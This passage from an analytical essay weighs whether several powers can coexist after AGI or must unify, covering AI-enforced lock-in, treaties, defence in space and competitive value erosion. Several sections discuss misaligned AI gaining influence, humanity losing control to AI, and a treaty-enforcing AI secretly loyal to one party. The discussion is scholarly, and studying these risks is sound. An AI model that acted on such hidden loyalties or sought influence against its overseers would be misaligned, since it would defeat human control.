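Still, a large lead in AI has to become a large lead in weapons, industry or control of territory before rivals catch up. Factories and armies grow more slowly than software, which can multiply in weeks. If physical capital doubles every year after AGI, as Davidson estimates, a four-month lead gives the leader only about a quarter more factories, which would not make a nuclear-armed rival surrender. To dominate from such a position, the leader would need something that works mainly through software or design, such as a way to cripple a rival's command systems or a dependable defence against its missiles. Otherwise, it would have to extend its lead from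 months to years by hoarding chips, keeping its discoveries secret or sabotaging the others. All of these take a deliberate and fairly ruthless effort, and the other powers have reason to resist it while they still can.

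## Whether several powers can last for thousands of years or longer

Even if no country or company uses AI to overpower the others, a multipolar future requires several powers to coexist for thousands of years without one conquering or absorbing the rest. Fifty years of balance would be weak evidence that they could coexist that long. Some writers expect separate powers to unite eventually, whatever happens during the AI transition. Others think technology could keep them separate permanently.

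### The case for eventual unification

Bostrom's singleton hypothesis is that a singleton will eventually form, and he supports it first with history. People once lived in bands of hunter-gatherers, then in chiefdoms, city-states and nation states, and they have since added regional alliances and international organisations. If this trend towards larger units continues for long enough, it ends with one unit.

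Bostrom also thinks people may come to want a singleton because some problems may be unsolvable without one, such as arms races or a race to colonise space in which each group burns up resources to get ahead of the others. Support for a single authority could grow as these problems got worse, or after a catastrophe that made them vivid. The League of Nations and the United Nations each followed a world war. Better surveillance and reliable lie detection could help such an authority form and then prevent challengers from emerging. He acknowledges that widespread encryption would make this harder for a singleton that relied on strong central control.

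*Why a World State is Inevitable* (Alexander Wendt, 2003) cites Robert Carneiro's estimate that there were 600,000 independent political communities in 1000 BC, compared with about 200 today. The number has halved roughly every 260 years on average, and at that pace it would reach one in another 2,000 years. But the number of states rose in the twentieth century as colonies became independent. The last merger may also be much harder than the earlier ones, because the last two powers would probably be the best armed in history.

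Wendt guesses that a world state will emerge within 100 to 200 years, though he puts a question mark after the figure. He defines a world state as an organisation with a global monopoly on the legitimate use of organised violence. It would not need a president or a single army, and he thinks a completed European Union that covered the whole world would qualify.

Wendt starts by arguing that states that distrust one another compete to build better weapons, so war between equals becomes more and more destructive. Missiles also make borders poor protection. The political theorist Daniel Deudney argues that states therefore have more and more reason to accept a common power above them, as individuals do within a state. Wendt thinks this reasoning is incomplete, because anyone who attacks a nuclear state can expect to be destroyed in return. Rivals may therefore prefer a standoff to giving up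 their sovereignty, as they did in the Cold War. And even if all would be safer under a common authority, none may trust the others enough to submit first.

To fill the gap, Wendt adds a desire for recognition, an idea he takes from Hegel. People want others to accept them as having rights, and they will sometimes die for it. Wendt thinks this desire pushes the world through five stages. States begin as enemies that accept no limits on what they may do to each other. They come to respect one another's sovereignty while still fighting limited wars, then give up war, then promise to defend each other. Even then, any state could leave the arrangement, rearm and attack, so everyone's rights still depend on the goodwill of others. Only a world state, the fifth stage, can guarantee those rights. The great powers have the most to lose from this last step, but Wendt expects them to take it once small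 states and armed groups have weapons that can seriously hurt them.

In Wendt's account, history can go backwards. He argues that if someone conquered the world but denied their subjects equal standing, the empire would eventually break up and the process would start again.

Shannon (2005), in *Wendt's Violation of the Constructivist Project*, objects that very little besides death is beyond the power of free will. The theory is also hard to test, because it allows for setbacks and sets no deadline, so almost any century of war or peace would fit it. AI might also weaken the theory's central mechanism, the struggle for recognition. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), William MacAskill points out that most future beings will probably be AI systems whose preferences someone has chosen, and that a ruler could design a population to support the regime. Such a population would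 not struggle for recognition, either against an emperor or across a border. Either an unjust world empire or a divided world might then last, although Wendt expects both to fail.

Assadi reads the same history differently. No state has ever ruled the whole world, and since the very beginning of life no organism has included all living things. Even a world government that lasted a million years might then dissolve into competing states. Complex life could survive on Earth for another one or two billion years, so that government would have ruled for at most 0.1 per cent of that time.

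The absence of a world state so far is weaker evidence than it seems that several powers can last. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman note in Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023) that a world government has been technically possible only for a short time. A survey of today's states might also fail to show where one could come from. Assadi imagines someone in the year 600 asking whether a single state would ever control the Middle East and North Africa. That person would have studied the Persian and Byzantine empires and missed the rise of Islam.

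### The arithmetic of persistence

If unification is irreversible and has the same chance *p* in each century, the probability that there are still several powers after *n* centuries is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With an illustrative *p* of 1 per cent, that probability is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent, after 10,000 years and almost zero after a million. With a smaller constant *p*, unification would probably take longer, but it would still become almost certain eventually.

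The result changes if the chance falls quickly enough. Suppose it starts at 10 per cent and halves every century. The probability that several powers survive indefinitely is

(1 − 0.1) × (1 − 0.05) × (1 − 0.025) × …

which comes to about 81 per cent. The first century is ten times as dangerous as in the previous example, but nearly all the danger is over within a few hundred years.

Several powers can last indefinitely only if the chances of unification in all future centuries add up to a finite total. If the chance is 10 per cent in the first century and halves every century after that, the total is 20 per cent. But if the chance is 10 per cent divided by the number of the century, so that it is 5 per cent in the second century and about 3.3 per cent in the third, the total is infinite even though the chance falls towards zero. Unification is then certain to happen eventually, although it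 may take an extremely long time.

| Chance of unification per century | Several powers after 1,000 years | After 10,000 years | After a million years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 1% | 90% | 37% | Practically 0 |
| 10%, then 5%, 3.3%, 2.5% … | 74% | 59% | 37% |
| 10%, then 5%, 2.5%, 1.25% … | 81% | 81% | 81% |

If single powers can also break up, neither arrangement is permanent. Let *a* be the chance per century that several powers unite and *b* the chance per century that a single power breaks up. Over a very long time there will be about as many unifications as break-ups. So if *m* is the share of time with several powers, *ma* = (1 − *m*)*b*, which gives

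*m* = *b*/(*a* + *b*)

Under this formula, Assadi's million-year government seems to give less support to the case for several powers. If single powers last a million years on average, *b* is 0.01 per cent. If the successor states take 10,000 years on average to reunite, *a* is 1 per cent, and there are several powers only about 1 per cent of the time. The shares would be equal only if reunification also took a million years on average.

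The formula measures time, which may be a poor guide to whose values shape the future. A government that ruled for a million years could design the populations of all the states that followed it. Those states would be separate powers but might still share one set of values.

Bostrom's and Wendt's arguments require *a* to stay high enough for long enough, and *b* to become very low once the world has united. Several powers will last only if *a* falls quickly or *b* stays well above *a*.

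### How a political order could become permanent

After lock-in, far fewer long-run outcomes remain likely, though society can still change. Finnveden and colleagues define lock-in by what a very well-informed observer could predict, so it includes a case where a dictator may be free to give up power but almost certainly never will.

Lock-in also doesn't require a single ruler. In one of their examples, independent groups send settlers in different directions, after which nobody can ever coordinate them all.

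They argue that if society has some fixed chance each year of entering a stable state, it will eventually enter one. This resembles the argument for a singleton, except that the stable state could be permanent division. Suppose each century brings a 1 per cent chance of permanent unification and a 3 per cent chance of permanent division. The probability that the world ends up divided is then 3/(1 + 3), or 75 per cent.

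Finnveden and colleagues then explain how AGI could make an institution last for millions of years. The institution first has to preserve its purpose. Written laws leave many cases undecided, and their authors die. An institution with AGI could store whole minds, either copies of its founders or AI systems trained to understand exactly what the founders wanted, and consult them about new cases. It could keep several copies and accept the majority answer. Suppose, for illustration, that each of three copies has an independent 1 per cent chance of corruption between checks. The chance that most of them are corrupt is then about 0.03 per cent. With five copies, it is about 0.001 per cent. Keeping the copies in different places would prevent a local disaster from destroying them all.

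The institution then needs staff who will carry out its purpose. Aligned AI systems could replace soldiers and officials, whose disloyalty has brought down many governments. Finnveden and colleagues think that human-level AI would be good enough for this work, and that people could probably learn to align it given enough time and money. A dominant institution could use slow and expensive methods because it could forbid anyone to use cheaper, less reliable AI.

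AI systems might still change their goals as they learned about the world. To prevent this, the institution could reset them often, use copies with less exposure to new ideas to supervise them, and reload the original version for difficult decisions. MacAskill compares reloading the original to asking Madison and Hamilton what the American Constitution means instead of leaving it to the Supreme Court. If some argument kept changing the systems' minds, a cautious enough institution could forbid them to think about it. That would make the institution more stable, but could also preserve a moral mistake for ever.

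Finally, the institution has to survive disasters and enemies. Finnveden and colleagues cite the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate that natural disasters have about a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing an existential catastrophe this century. An AI civilisation would be even safer, because it could run on nuclear power or stored energy if dust from an asteroid impact blocked the sun for years. It could deal with rebels by having loyal AI systems watch the population, since those systems would far outnumber people.

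Finnveden and colleagues think the arguments about storing values and surviving disruption are solid, but are less certain about alignment and drift. They are most confident about stability for millions of years on Earth, because a society willing to stagnate could avoid most sources of change. Leaving aside alien civilisations, they think it more likely than not that a society could remain stable for a trillion years. They are judging what is feasible, and make no similar claim that anyone will choose to do it.

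The last step assumes that the institution already has uncontested military and economic dominance. Two rival powers could both store their values and automate their armies, but neither could ban the other's AI or watch the other's population, and a power that stopped all research might fall behind. Outsiders have ended many regimes. Nazi Germany, which was meant to last a thousand years, lasted twelve, and the Aztec empire survived for about a century before the Spanish and their local allies invaded. AGI could therefore make a united world very hard to break up while leaving a divided world still able to unite. In the notation above, it lowers *b* more reliably than *a*, which favours the singleton hypothesis unless something else protects the separate powers.

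An institution could also start with temporary security and extend it. MacAskill describes a world government that makes itself safe for ten years, uses those years to secure the next twenty, and uses those to secure another forty. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". If the government has a 10 per cent chance of failure in every period, however, it has a 35 per cent chance of lasting 10,000 years and a 17 per cent chance of lasting a million. For a good chance of lasting indefinitely, its risk of failure has to fall from one period to the next. The same is true of rival powers that use each period of peace to prepare for a longer one.

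### Treaties that AI enforces

Rivals often fail to reach a peaceful bargain because neither can bind its own future government. In Assadi's example, two countries agree that the first would have a 60 per cent chance of winning a war over some disputed resources. They could divide the resources in that proportion and avoid the war. But control of 60 per cent would make the first country stronger, and it might then demand the rest. The second country may therefore prefer to fight while it still can.

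One remedy is for both countries to deposit a large sum that they forfeit if they break the agreement. Jon Hovi and his collaborators proposed this for environmental treaties, and Assadi suggests using it for peace treaties. But the deposit would have to be worth more than a country could gain by cheating, and no deposit would deter a government that expected to take over the world.

AI could bind the parties more directly, as in the treaty that Matolcsi describes. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that the parties might jointly design the AI systems that enforce it. MacAskill describes a version in which each country builds the treaty into all of its own military and police AI and lets the other verify this, so there is no separate enforcer. This version would require a much better understanding of neural networks than anyone has now. If it worked, war between the parties would become nearly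 impossible, and *a* would fall sharply.

Each party would have an enormous incentive to sabotage the design. Assadi cites the 2015 Underhanded C Contest, a competition to write programs that look correct but secretly misbehave. The organisers, working with the Nuclear Threat Initiative, asked for software to check whether an object was a nuclear warhead. The winning program changed how much of the measurement it compared, so an object with very little fissile material could pass as a warhead. A state could have used it to get credit for dismantling warheads it had kept.

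Stricter programming methods might have blocked that trick, but today's neural networks are far harder to check than a short program in C. Finnveden and colleagues hope that many copies of an AGI could each examine a small part of a network until together they understood all of it. Each country would then need inspectors that its rival had not corrupted. A mistake could be worse than having no treaty, because an enforcer secretly loyal to one party would already have the weapons to conquer the others.

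Bostrom would probably count a treaty that nobody can leave as a singleton. Wendt would probably call it a world state, provided the parties accepted its authority as legitimate, because his definition lets a world state leave national armies and most local decisions in place. Assadi thinks the boundary is vague, and is unsure whether the United States was one state or many under the Articles of Confederation, from 1781 to 1789.

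So the firmer such a treaty is, the less clearly it preserves several centres of power. The governments may still choose what to do with their own territories, but the territories all depend on the same enforcer, and a serious flaw in its goals could ruin them all.

### Defence and distance

Separate powers would not need a common enforcer if none of them could gain by attacking another. Robert Jervis's *Cooperation under the Security Dilemma* (1978), a classic paper in international relations, distinguishes between conditions that make it easier to destroy an enemy's army and take its land and conditions that make it easier to protect one's own. When defence has the advantage, a state can let its neighbour grow stronger without fearing for its own survival. Jervis adds that states are safer still if they can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones, because a country can then arm itself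 without alarming others.

Defence-dominance means that holding territory or resources is much easier than taking them. In the past, this has always been temporary. MacAskill mentions castles and trenches, which protected defenders until attackers found ways to overcome them. Assadi gives the example of the Andaman Islands in the Indian Ocean, where the sea shielded hunter-gatherers from farming societies until sailors could reach them.

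Space might provide more lasting protection if, as MacAskill and Assadi argue, distance makes star systems defensible. The original division of the stars would then matter a great deal. MacAskill considers several ways to divide them, including finders keepers, which would give most of the stars permanently to whoever was strongest when settlement began, and an auction, which would favour whoever was richest at the time. The division might also happen quickly. He estimates that minutes or hours of the sun's output could send small spacecraft to every star system in the galaxy and to all the galaxies beyond it.

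Nobody has tested whether star systems are defensible. It might be much easier to wreck a settlement from a distance than to occupy it, and a power that could wreck settlements this way could demand obedience without landing. Defence-dominance also prevents only conquest, and star systems could change hands in other ways. MacAskill allows that owners may sell them or give them away, and their governments might merge by choice. If one power had more to offer than all the others, it could slowly acquire star systems that it could not take by force.

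Over still longer periods, the expansion of the universe pulls distant galaxies apart. The astronomer Arthur Eddington realised this in the early 1930s. *A Cosmic Archipelago*, a history of ideas about multiple universes, quotes his prediction that the universe would become "virtually a number of disconnected universes". No light or spacecraft leaving Earth today can reach galaxies beyond a certain distance. *A Map of the Universe* puts the limit at galaxies with a redshift of 1.69, meaning their light has stretched to 2.69 times its original wavelength when it reaches us. The *Encyclopedia of Astrophysics* (2025) gives a redshift of about 1.8, and adds that most galaxies in images such as the Hubble Deep Field are already too far away for us ever to see them as they are now.

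*Philosophical aspects of modern cosmology* (2014) reports that gravity holds together systems smaller than roughly a cluster of galaxies, so the Milky Way and its nearest neighbours will stay within reach of one another despite the expansion of the universe. Assadi, citing Ord, says that expansion will isolate groups of galaxies from each other in tens of billions of years. If the chance of unification stayed at 1 per cent per century, several powers within one group would almost certainly be unified before then. Even if they lasted, isolation from other groups would not protect them from each other.

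Powers in different galaxy groups are much safer from one another. Even at nearly the speed of light, a fleet would take millions of years to travel between groups, so the chance of conquest in any one century is tiny long before the expansion of the universe makes it zero. Once the powers are out of contact, however, they no longer form a multipolar future as defined here.

Contact with alien civilisations could add to the number of powers. *Long-term implications of observing an expanding cosmological civilization* (Olson 2016) models the boundaries between civilisations that spread through space from different starting points. A civilisation that can already see another one expanding when it sets out is at a disadvantage. Better engines help it only up to a point, beyond which a higher maximum speed does more for the civilisation with the head start. So even if life from Earth formed a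 singleton, it might eventually meet a neighbour that it could not remove.

### If attack is easier than defence

Future technology may favour attackers instead. Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) considers the possibility that continued invention will eventually produce a technology that makes the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless policing and global governance improve greatly. This technology might be a cheap weapon that a few people could make from common materials and use to destroy a city, or one that lets a state destroy its rivals safely by striking first.

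Several powers might destroy one another, or they might unite to avoid destruction. If the chance of unification were 1 per cent each century, the probability that several powers would remain after 10,000 years would be about 37 per cent. Adding a separate 1 per cent chance of ruin each century would lower it to about 13 per cent. In practice the two chances would probably rise together, because governments that feared ruin would have more reason to accept a common authority.

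Whether preventing destruction requires a single authority depends on who can cause it. If small groups can, several states could each police their own territory, but each would want to inspect the others, because one careless state could let a disaster happen to all of them. If the threat comes from the states themselves, domestic policing does not help, and they need either a way to retaliate or a treaty they cannot break.

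The danger should diminish once the powers have spread to several star systems, because a weapon that ruins one planet would leave the others intact. Centralisation also has risks. Finnveden and colleagues are most uncertain about cybersecurity among the threats to a dominant institution. They suggest that a hack might do worldwide damage in a centralised system that it could not do in a decentralised one. That would make a single power more likely to break up.

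At technological maturity, when no major technology is left to invent, new weapons would stop upsetting the balance. This would stabilise a world of several powers only if defence had held the advantage up to that point and still had it. If attack had the advantage, maturity would make the danger permanent, and the powers would face something like the constant risk in the first row of the table. A singleton that had survived until then would no longer need to fear that a new invention would give its opponents a decisive weapon.

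Neither a singleton nor a group of rival powers could last for ever. Technically Exists' *Singletons and universal inevitable threats* (2018) points out that no agency could prevent the heat death of the universe, which would leave no usable energy. Since this would end both arrangements, it gives no reason to expect one rather than the other.

Most of the protections that could keep several powers in existence arrive late. Distance protects them only once space settlement has spread far enough, technological maturity may take a long time, and cosmic isolation takes billions of years. MacAskill thinks a permanent balance of power is possible, but he expects rapid AI progress to first make one country or alliance far more powerful than all the others. To benefit from defence in space, the other powers would have to come out of that period still independent and with a share of the stars. AI-enforced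 treaties are the main protection that might be ready in time, but they are also the protection most likely to turn several powers into one.

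## What long competition does to the values of the competitors

Several powers could coexist for millions of years without any of them keeping its original values. A state might never lose a war and yet change a little in every generation to keep up with its neighbours. Eventually it might still be independent but no longer use its share of future resources for anything its founders cared about.

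### Futures that nobody chooses

Assadi calls a future "evolutionary" if competition takes the world in a direction that almost no one would have chosen. The spread of farming is a past example. Farming gets more food from the same land than hunting and gathering, so farming societies had more people and tended to win when the two fought over territory. Over thousands of years, hunter-gatherers moved away, died out or took up farming. Early farmers ate worse and had more disease than hunter-gatherers, and the writer Jared Diamond called the change "the worst mistake in the history of the human race". Assadi replies that it was not really a mistake, because nobody decided on it.

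A future is evolutionary if the world ends up lastingly and significantly different from what the dominant powers would have chosen beforehand if they could. Such a future need not be bad. A bargain that gives each power part of what it wanted doesn't count, because the powers chose the result, even if it satisfies none of them completely. Competition that people set up for a purpose, such as an election, doesn't count either.

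Competition could make certain practices permanent. Farming societies eventually gave way to industrial ones because new inventions changed which practices gave a society an advantage. If invention one day stops, the practices that give the greatest advantage at that point may continue to do so indefinitely. Competition could also change what the competitors want. A world government might later end the competition and choose a future, but competition would already have shaped the values of the people choosing.

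Digital minds could change especially fast because their owners could copy and edit them. A mind that concentrated better, enjoyed its work more or was more afraid of failing would get more of the jobs, and its owners would make more copies of it. Traits that didn't help a mind get work might fade.

Competition seems to constrain modern societies only weakly. Many countries restrict nuclear power more than fossil fuels, although nuclear power is generally safer and pollution from fossil fuels leads to lost working days and medical bills. Constitutions and religions last for centuries without any obvious competitive benefit. Assadi gives two reasons why this freedom may not last. Incomes are far above subsistence, so societies can afford unprofitable practices, but this surplus will disappear if population keeps growing after output stops. Technology also changes so quickly that competition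 has little time to weed out practices that do badly under any one set of conditions, but it would have plenty of time once invention slowed down.

Allan Dafoe, who studies the governance of AI, coined the term "value erosion" for the possibility that competition permanently destroys most of the future's potential value. A future that nobody chose could still be good, since competition produced much of the present world, which contains many good things. But succeeding in competition is different from being morally good, and it would be strange if the two always went together. If the best possible future is many times better than a good one, even a modest mismatch between what succeeds and what is good could lose most of the potential value.

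### Minds that keep only what pays

Nick Bostrom's *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004) describes how competition could remove the things that make life worth living. He imagines a society of uploaded human minds. An upload that is bad at mathematics could buy a better mathematics module from a specialist firm, and in time firms might sell modules for most of what a mind does. Standard modules would be cheaper and better than the originals, so uploads that used more of them would outcompete the rest. Eventually uploads might consist entirely of these modules, and such a collection might not be conscious. The economy could then be more intelligent and complex than any before it, without containing anyone whose welfare mattered.

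The danger that competition will eliminate consciousness depends on whether unconscious machinery can do everything conscious minds do with fewer resources. If any system clever enough to run a business is automatically conscious, competition can't eliminate consciousness. But if consciousness depends on particular details of how brains work, it could disappear without anyone noticing, because the modules that replace conscious minds might still produce the same remarks about having feelings.

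Bostrom also considers a society that remains conscious but has no fun. People enjoy humour, love, games and art partly because a taste for such things helped their ancestors survive and reproduce. In a future economy, minds that do dull work without pause might outcompete the rest. One objection is that competition might preserve wit and art because they display a mind's abilities in a way that is hard to fake, as a peacock's tail displays its health. But digital minds may have easier ways to prove their abilities, such as letting an inspector examine them.

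In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom suggests that a singleton could avoid these outcomes by changing which traits lead to success. For instance, it might tax away the advantage of minds that had given up consciousness. Several powers could do the same only if all of them enforced the tax, because a power that didn't would attract the most productive minds.

### A race for the stars

Hanson (1998) argues in *Burning the Cosmic Commons* that settling space could select very strongly for one kind of behaviour. In his model, colonists send out "seeds", spacecraft that can start a colony at an "oasis", such as a star. Each colony builds up resources and then launches seeds of its own. The first seed to reach an empty oasis gets it, because property rights would be hard to enforce at the frontier. Colonists start with varied values or change them along the way, and each colony decides for itself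 what to do.

Let *N* be the number of seeds a colony launches, and *A* the number that must set out for one to survive the journey on average. If every target is still empty, the number of new colonies it founds is

*G* = *N*/*A* = *R*/(*CA*)

where *R* is what the colony can spend on seeds after paying for launch facilities and *C* is the cost of each seed. A colony that waits longer has more to spend. Faster or tougher seeds cost more, and more of them die on a longer journey.

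Suppose that each colony at the front of the expansion founds two others. Some of them could launch sooner, with fewer resources, or aim farther away and accept heavier losses. They would found fewer colonies but get ahead of everyone else and become the new front. This can continue until colonies have no spare offspring left to trade for speed. If *x* is the distance between one generation of colonies and the next and *T* is the time between them, the colonists left at the front are those who maximize *x*/*T* while keeping *G* at 1 or more. Each colony there founds exactly one other on average, so a colony that launches a million seeds loses, on average, all but one of them.

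Such losses make tough seeds very valuable. If every light-year is equally dangerous, making seeds twice as tough reduces *A* to its square root. When *A* is a trillion, a million of these tougher seeds are therefore worth as much as a trillion ordinary ones.

A front-line colony that uses resources for anything other than expansion reduces its chance of having descendants at the front. Suppose, to use an invented figure, that a colony diverts 1 per cent of the resources it has for founding new colonies to making its inhabitants happy, and that its descendants do the same. If they still keep pace with the front, each colony founds an average of 0.99 others instead of 1. Compared with a rival that diverts nothing, the colony's expected number of descendants at the front is 90 per cent as large after 10 generations, 37 per cent after 100, and about 0.004 per cent after 1,000.

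The number of generations therefore matters a great deal. *Space races*, a paper from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, points out that Hanson's settlers make short hops, which gives evolution many generations to work on. It instead considers long-range settlement, which takes few generations and limited resources, and suggests that competition might then produce different strategies. If settlers reached most galaxies directly from one starting point, selection would have hardly any time to act along the way.

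Most of the settled universe would lie far behind the front. Hanson finds that later generations on average fall farther behind it and wait longer before launching. They still care about being near it, because he assumes that all colonists share the same preferences, which selection at the front has shaped. So they ignore resources that grow too slowly, and the few who remain after a colony has launched its seeds are in a hurry to leave. He expects the regions behind the front to be quiet, with most of the resources that support fast growth used up and large amounts of slower ones untouched.

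The colonists thus burn the best of the commons as fuel and abandon much of the rest. A group that wanted to live behind the front could have plenty of resources left to use. The model leaves out such a group because it gives everyone the same preferences. Anyone hoping to avoid Hanson's conclusion mainly needs to know whether such a group could survive the race while keeping its own values.

The colonists might also agree not to race. Hanson (2008) writes in *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* that the mix of behaviour will depend on how strongly our descendants coordinate during a crucial era. Living things have so far coordinated only locally, within a body or a tribe, and competed with everything outside it.

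### A lower bound on the danger

Assadi identifies three conditions that could stop competition from deciding the future. A world government could ban practices that give a competitive advantage but that nobody wants. Separate powers could coordinate strongly enough to enforce such bans themselves. Or defence could be so much easier than attack that each power could ignore its competitors without losing anything to them.

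Coordination without a government sometimes works. In the 1970s the fishers of Alanya, in Turkey, were at risk of overfishing. They limited the number of licences, divided the sea into numbered spots and drew lots for them. Each boat moved along one spot a day, so everyone got a turn at the good places, and the fishers enforced the rules themselves. Governments have also limited the chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Giving up a military or economic advantage would be much harder, since a single power that cheated might come to dominate the others.

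If competition decides the future whenever all three conditions are absent, then

P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither of the others)

With invented probabilities of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.5, the bound is 0.21. If the future is certain to have several powers and no world government, the first probability becomes 1 and the bound rises to 0.35.

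The real figure could be higher, because a world government might fail to control competition among its own subjects, or might not try. It could also be lower, because humanity might first go extinct or lose control to AI. If the chance of that is 20 per cent, Assadi would multiply by 0.8, which reduces 0.21 to about 0.17.

The three probabilities also depend on one another. There might be no world government because territory is easy to defend. Someone who learns that no world government will form should then think a strong defensive advantage more likely, and lower the last factor. Multiplying separate estimates of the factors may therefore give too high a bound.

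The weakest assumption is that competition always prevails when nothing on the list prevents it. If it prevailed in only 60 per cent of such cases, the estimate of 0.21 would fall to about 0.13. Assadi finds it hard to see how else humanity could avoid an evolutionary future, but that doesn't prove there is no other way.

The calculation shows how much confidence it takes to dismiss the danger. Someone who was 80 per cent sure of each protection, even after learning that the earlier ones had failed, would still get a bound of 0.8 per cent. But the remedies may be dangerous too. Assadi quotes the economist Bryan Caplan's warning that a global totalitarian state could stagnate without falling behind anyone, and might be more stable as a result. And the more firmly someone believes that competition overrides deliberate choices, the less reason they have to expect their own choices to stop it.

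### How quickly a small disadvantage adds up

Suppose a group holds 90 per cent of all resources and a rival holds the rest. The group spends slightly more on things it values for their own sake, so it grows 0.1 percentage points a year more slowly. It starts with nine times as much as its rival, and after *t* years the ratio is about

9 × *e*^(−0.001*t*)

The two are equal when this ratio reaches 1, which takes ln(9)/0.001, or about 2,200 years. The table gives the times for this and other invented differences in growth.

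| Group's yearly disadvantage | Falls from 90% to 50% | To 10% | To 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percentage point | 220 years | 440 years | 680 years |
| 0.1 points | 2,200 years | 4,400 years | 6,800 years |
| 0.01 points | 22,000 years | 44,000 years | 68,000 years |

A disadvantage too small for any economist to measure could therefore ruin the group well within the life of a million-year civilisation. In the meantime, if the group grows at all, it has more than it started with, so its members may see no reason to change course.

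However, growth cannot continue at these rates forever. MacAskill and Assadi's estimate of 10²² reachable star systems gives a rough idea of how much room is left. Suppose the rival's resources grow 10²²-fold before it runs out of space. If the group grows at 99 per cent of the rival's rate, its resources grow about 10^21.78-fold and its share falls from 90 per cent to 84. If it grows at only 90 per cent of the rival's rate, its share falls to about 5 per cent. So if the race ends when the unclaimed resources run out, a group may keep most of its share despite a slight handicap, but not despite a substantial one. The race may continue after that if a more competitive group can still buy or seize territory from the others.

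### Competing first and spending later

A group can avoid even a small handicap by postponing whatever it values. While groups are still competing for resources, it saves, expands and builds weapons exactly as its most ruthless rival would. It turns to happiness, art or anything else only when nobody can take its territory. Assadi traces this argument to Carl Shulman in 2012 and says Paul Christiano elaborated it the following year.

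Space settlement is the clearest case. A spacecraft has to carry fuel, shielding, machinery and an enormous amount of information about how to start a colony. Instructions to create good lives at the end would add very little. If they slowed the craft by one part in a trillion, it would be a hundredth of a light-year behind a craft without them after travelling 10 billion light-years, which is less than it might lose through an unlucky collision with dust. Even this delay would matter over an infinite distance, but the expansion of the universe limits how far anyone can go.

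A patient group would also burn resources for speed at first, since reaching more stars would give it more to use later. But this becomes less worthwhile as the universe fills up. When a colony has no empty stars within reach, it gains nothing by turning its own stars into fuel, and the group can keep whatever is left for its original purpose.

If Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman are right that an institution could store its values for millions of years, it could also keep them throughout a long competition. Small mutations would then be less likely to wear its values away than they are to change the traits of animals, which are passed on with errors. The institution could even let unconscious machines do its work for a while and keep its conscious members in storage. The outcome would then depend on whether the machines gave power back at the end, which is a problem of alignment.

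Someone has to be willing to wait, though. People who want a good life now, for themselves or their children, lose most of what they want by postponing it for millions of years, while people who care about the total value of the long-run future lose much less. Competition would therefore still favour the values of patient people and of AI systems to which a delay makes no difference. Assadi is unsure whether people would give up enough present consumption.

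A patient group also needs to reach a point where it can safely stop competing. If attackers can still take its stars after the race, it has to keep investing in defence, perhaps for ever, and never begins the spending it postponed. The argument therefore explains how a patient group could take advantage of defence-dominance once it arrives, but gives no reason to expect that it will.

Brian Tomasik's *The Future of Darwinism* (2013) asks whether evolution will favour altruism or work against it, and Assadi describes Tomasik as more sceptical than Shulman and Christiano. One reason for doubt is that nobody may send out spacecraft with generous instructions, since the people who paid for them would get nothing back. Another is that the race itself could do harm if the minds that run the ships and factories can suffer. A group that won half the universe this way might have to make up for a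 great deal of misery before it did any good on balance.

### Copying the winning strategy

Waiting does not help a group that cannot keep up in the meantime. Paul Christiano's *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019) considers whether humans could keep up with misaligned AI, and the reasoning extends to other rivals. The assumption is that whatever strategy an unaligned AI could use to gain influence over the long-run future, humans with similar resources could use a similar one and gain about as much. The influence has to be flexible, like money or knowledge, so that the humans can decide later what to use it for.

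The name comes from game theory. In certain symmetrical games where an extra move can never hurt, the second player cannot have a winning strategy. If the second player had one, the first player could make any opening move and then follow the same strategy.

Jessica Taylor, an AI researcher, applied similar reasoning to influence. In her example, humans control 99 per cent of the world's resources and a misaligned AI controls 1 per cent. The humans divide themselves into 99 groups, each with as much as the AI, and each group copies the AI's approach. By symmetry, all one hundred parties can expect equal shares, so the humans should keep 99 per cent on average. They don't have to be as clever as the misaligned AI, as long as they have equally capable AI working for them.

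If this is right, competition selects for effective ways of gaining influence, whatever the influence is for. A group that wants happiness and a group that wants paperclips would build the same factories and save at the same rate.

Christiano does not think the assumption always holds, and his essay lists eleven ways it could fail. A comment on the essay, *Categorising the ways that the strategy-stealing assumption can fail*, sorts them by cause. Several of the failures arise because some goals are easier to pursue than others. It is easier to build an AI that pursues something its makers can check, such as profit, than one that pursues something they can't, such as wisdom. The same is true of institutions, and large alliances coordinate more easily around a simple goal. A group with complicated values could therefore fall behind even if it tried to copy everything its rivals did.

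Some groups also need living people to work out what their resources are ultimately for. An AI with a fixed goal could survive a plague that killed all those people and carry on as before. People can also be persuaded, which favours values that are easy to argue for.

As the comment points out, Taylor's argument also requires a zero-sum contest, in which whatever one side loses another gains, but in a real conflict everyone can lose. A power that cares little about destruction can demand concessions by threatening to destroy what the others value. The others cannot convincingly make the same threat if they would hate to carry it out.

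The AI theorist Wei Dai raised further objections in the discussion below Christiano's essay. Christiano had suggested that people who cared less about the long term would simply have less weight in it, and that AI which cared more might gain a one-time advantage. Wei Dai replied that a one-time advantage could still mean losing much of the universe's potential value, especially if people would regret their impatience after more thought. Suppose ten parties begin with equal resources, and nine of them spend half of theirs on the present before the long contest starts. The tenth party's share rises from 10 per cent to 18, and it keeps that share even if everyone competes equally well afterwards. Christiano agreed that he worried about people who neither understood nor cared about the long-term future, and added that some might hand their resources to an unaligned AI because it seemed a good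 idea at the time.

Wei Dai also doubted that people could copy a strategy too complicated for them to understand. If their AI respects their short-term wishes, including the mistaken ones, rivals will exploit the mistakes. Christiano answered that people could ask for something much broader, such as influence they could later use to get what they wanted, and leave a very capable AI to work out which resources would provide it. Wei Dai objected that Christiano's arguments elsewhere for the safety of such AI had used much narrower requests, such as scheduling an appointment for Tuesday. Christiano replied that those examples described a step in training, and that the finished system would act on what its users would want after reflection. The disagreement is about alignment. The better people can get AI to serve goals that are hard to state or check, the closer they can come to matching a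 rival with simple goals.

### Values that wash out and shares that last

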